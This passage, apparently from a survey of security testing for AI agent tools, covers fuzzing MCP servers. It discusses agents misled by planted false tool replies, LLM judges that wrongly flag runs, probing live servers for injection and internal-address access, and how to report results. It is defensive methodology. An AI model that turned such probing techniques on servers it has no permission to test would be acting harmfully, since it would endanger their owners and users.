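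Small changes to the test made a large difference. When the team removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs that relied on the false reply rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. Repeating a test sometimes changed the result too. Of 89 combinations of case and model with repeated runs, 11 moved to a different row of such a table between repetitions.

Automated judges were a poor substitute for human labelling when the team compared several of them with human verdicts on 120 runs. Two judges that received a description of the fault reached an F1 score of 0.82 for deciding whether the agent had relied on it, but found the exact step where this first happened only about half the time. They also wrongly flagged agents that had handled the fault correctly, in 16 of 20 runs for one judge and 16 of 30 for the other. They evidently treated the presence of a fault as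 a sign that the agent had erred.

These rates come from two simulated businesses and shouldn't be applied to agents in general. The problem of matching a claim to the right set of runs arises in any test of an agent, including fuzzing with false tool replies.

### Testing servers that are already in use

A repository contains a tool's code but not the credentials, database or network around it. Pei Chen and colleagues attribute 63.6% of their failed installations to missing outside dependencies, mainly access keys and infrastructure. A server in use has these, so testing it can reveal faults that a copy of the code would not show, such as a missing access check or a route into a company's internal network.

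For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources, including certificate logs and package registries, in four rounds in July 2026. He confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet by completing the protocol's opening exchange. He tested 414 of them with Corvus, a program with 13 modules that examine descriptions and settings and 21 that interact with the server. After checking the strongest findings by hand, he registered 68 GitHub security advisories, which are formal notices to a project's maintainers. When he published in August, 19 were public and 49 were still confidential to give developers time to respond.

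The ratio 68/414 is about 16%, but it isn't the share of vulnerable servers, because one server can have several vulnerabilities. The sample is also far from random. The 414 are about 2% of the roughly 21,000 MCP endpoints that an internet-wide search had found in May. Servers that rejected every probe or had gone offline weren't tested, and they may be more or less secure than the ones that were.

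Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard system for granting access. He later describes this as the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but servers without OAuth can still require an access key or token. In one round, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential, and he doesn't report this figure for the other rounds. Open access isn't always a fault, since a public weather tool, for example, may be meant for everyone.

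The individual cases show that testing from outside can find real flaws, but that the results can be hard to interpret. One search tool returned much more data when the query contained a fragment of database code, which is good evidence that it pasted queries straight into a database command. The maintainer released a fix. Another tool took 11.9 seconds to respond when asked to fetch an address that cloud servers use for internal credentials, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla concluded that the tool could reach the address, but a connection that hung until it timed out could cause the same delay. The maintainer then restricted the tool to approved addresses, which confirms that the restriction had been missing, but it remains unproven that the tool could reach the credentials.

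Findings on live servers are also hard to replay. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third round, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. Some may have been only briefly unreachable. A server that disappears after a report hasn't necessarily been repaired, and the same code may return at a new address.

The main limits are permission and side effects. Padilla tested only servers that anyone could reach without a credential, bypassed no access controls, limited his connections, and ran no tests meant to overload a server. He used harmless commands and kept no data. These are sensible precautions, but the owner of a public server has not necessarily agreed to a security test, and the law on this varies by country. An outsider also can't know in advance what a call will do. A test of `book_room` that seems harmless takes a real room away from someone, and a test of an email tool may send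 an email.

A tester can't reset someone else's server, measure its coverage or send it dozens of hostile calls a second, which rules out most of what makes fuzzing effective. It is better to fuzz a private copy thoroughly, then run a small set of checks on the live server with its owner's written permission, using test accounts. Padilla worked alone and hasn't yet measured the precision or recall of Corvus, so the 68 reviewed findings deserve more weight than the counts from its individual modules.

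### What a credible report states

Poor reporting is an old problem in fuzzing. The researchers behind *SoK* (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from leading venues and tried to reproduce parts of eight before proposing revised guidelines. For agent tools, the studies above suggest a report along these lines, for an invented server with 12 tools:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Code version, settings and protocol version; data reset before each run |
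| Tools reached | 12 listed; 9 accepted at least one call; 3 needed a payment account |
| Inputs and budget | 40 recorded calls as seeds; 10 minutes per tool; five runs |
| Failure rules | A crash; a file opened outside the folder; a reply that contradicts the calendar |
| Findings | 31 candidates; 6 false (19%); 17 duplicates; 8 distinct faults |
| Stability | 5 faults found in every run, 3 in only some |
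| Outside confirmation | Developers reproduced 6 faults and fixed 4 |
| Baseline | Same seeds, time and number of calls, without coverage feedback: 6 distinct faults |

The denominator should be the number of tools the fuzzer reached. If the report gave 12, readers would assume that the three inaccessible tools had passed. A claim about a particular situation needs an even narrower denominator, such as the 57 runs in SSCBench that had timely evidence.

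Duplicates can distort both the sample and the findings. Pei Chen and colleagues traced forks, copies and mirrors, which reduced their 64,611 servers to 46,327 distinct projects. One template accounted for 537 copies, so a single fault in it could be counted hundreds of times. About 30% of ToFu's candidates were also duplicates.

Anyone reporting fuzzing results should count the false discoveries, because the rate varies widely between methods. It was 3% for mcp-gateway's alerts, 46% for ToolFuzz's wrong-answer reports, and 90% for the dynamic mode of A.I.G. They should also say who checked the findings and whether anyone outside the team agreed.

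Repeated runs show how much a result depends on chance. ToFu's totals barely changed across three runs, but the set of reported bugs differed somewhat each time. Repetition matters even more when comparing two fuzzers. If both are equally good and each runs three times, there is a 1 in 20 chance that every run of the first beats every run of the second. With five runs each, the chance falls to 1 in 252.

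A fair comparison gives each fuzzer the same resources, but which resource to match depends on what is scarce. Ananto and colleagues gave ToFu 60 seconds per tool, ToolFuzz ten iterations and VIPER-MCP ten rounds. ToolFuzz made 21,614 language model calls in total and VIPER-MCP made 39,982, while ToFu needs only two per tool. No single limit would have suited all three, and the team sensibly declined to rank them. A team that claims its fuzzer is better should match the time, the number of tool calls and the spending on models as closely as it can, and publish whatever it couldn't match.

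If a fuzzer finds no failures in a tool, the report could give the number of calls the tool accepted, the arguments the fuzzer varied and the kinds of failure it could recognise, instead of calling the tool "secure", which the result does not prove. For `book_room`, that might be 25,000 accepted bookings of up to 30 days, with notes in English, checked for crashes and for disagreement with the calendar. Readers could then see that the fuzzer did not test a six-month booking.
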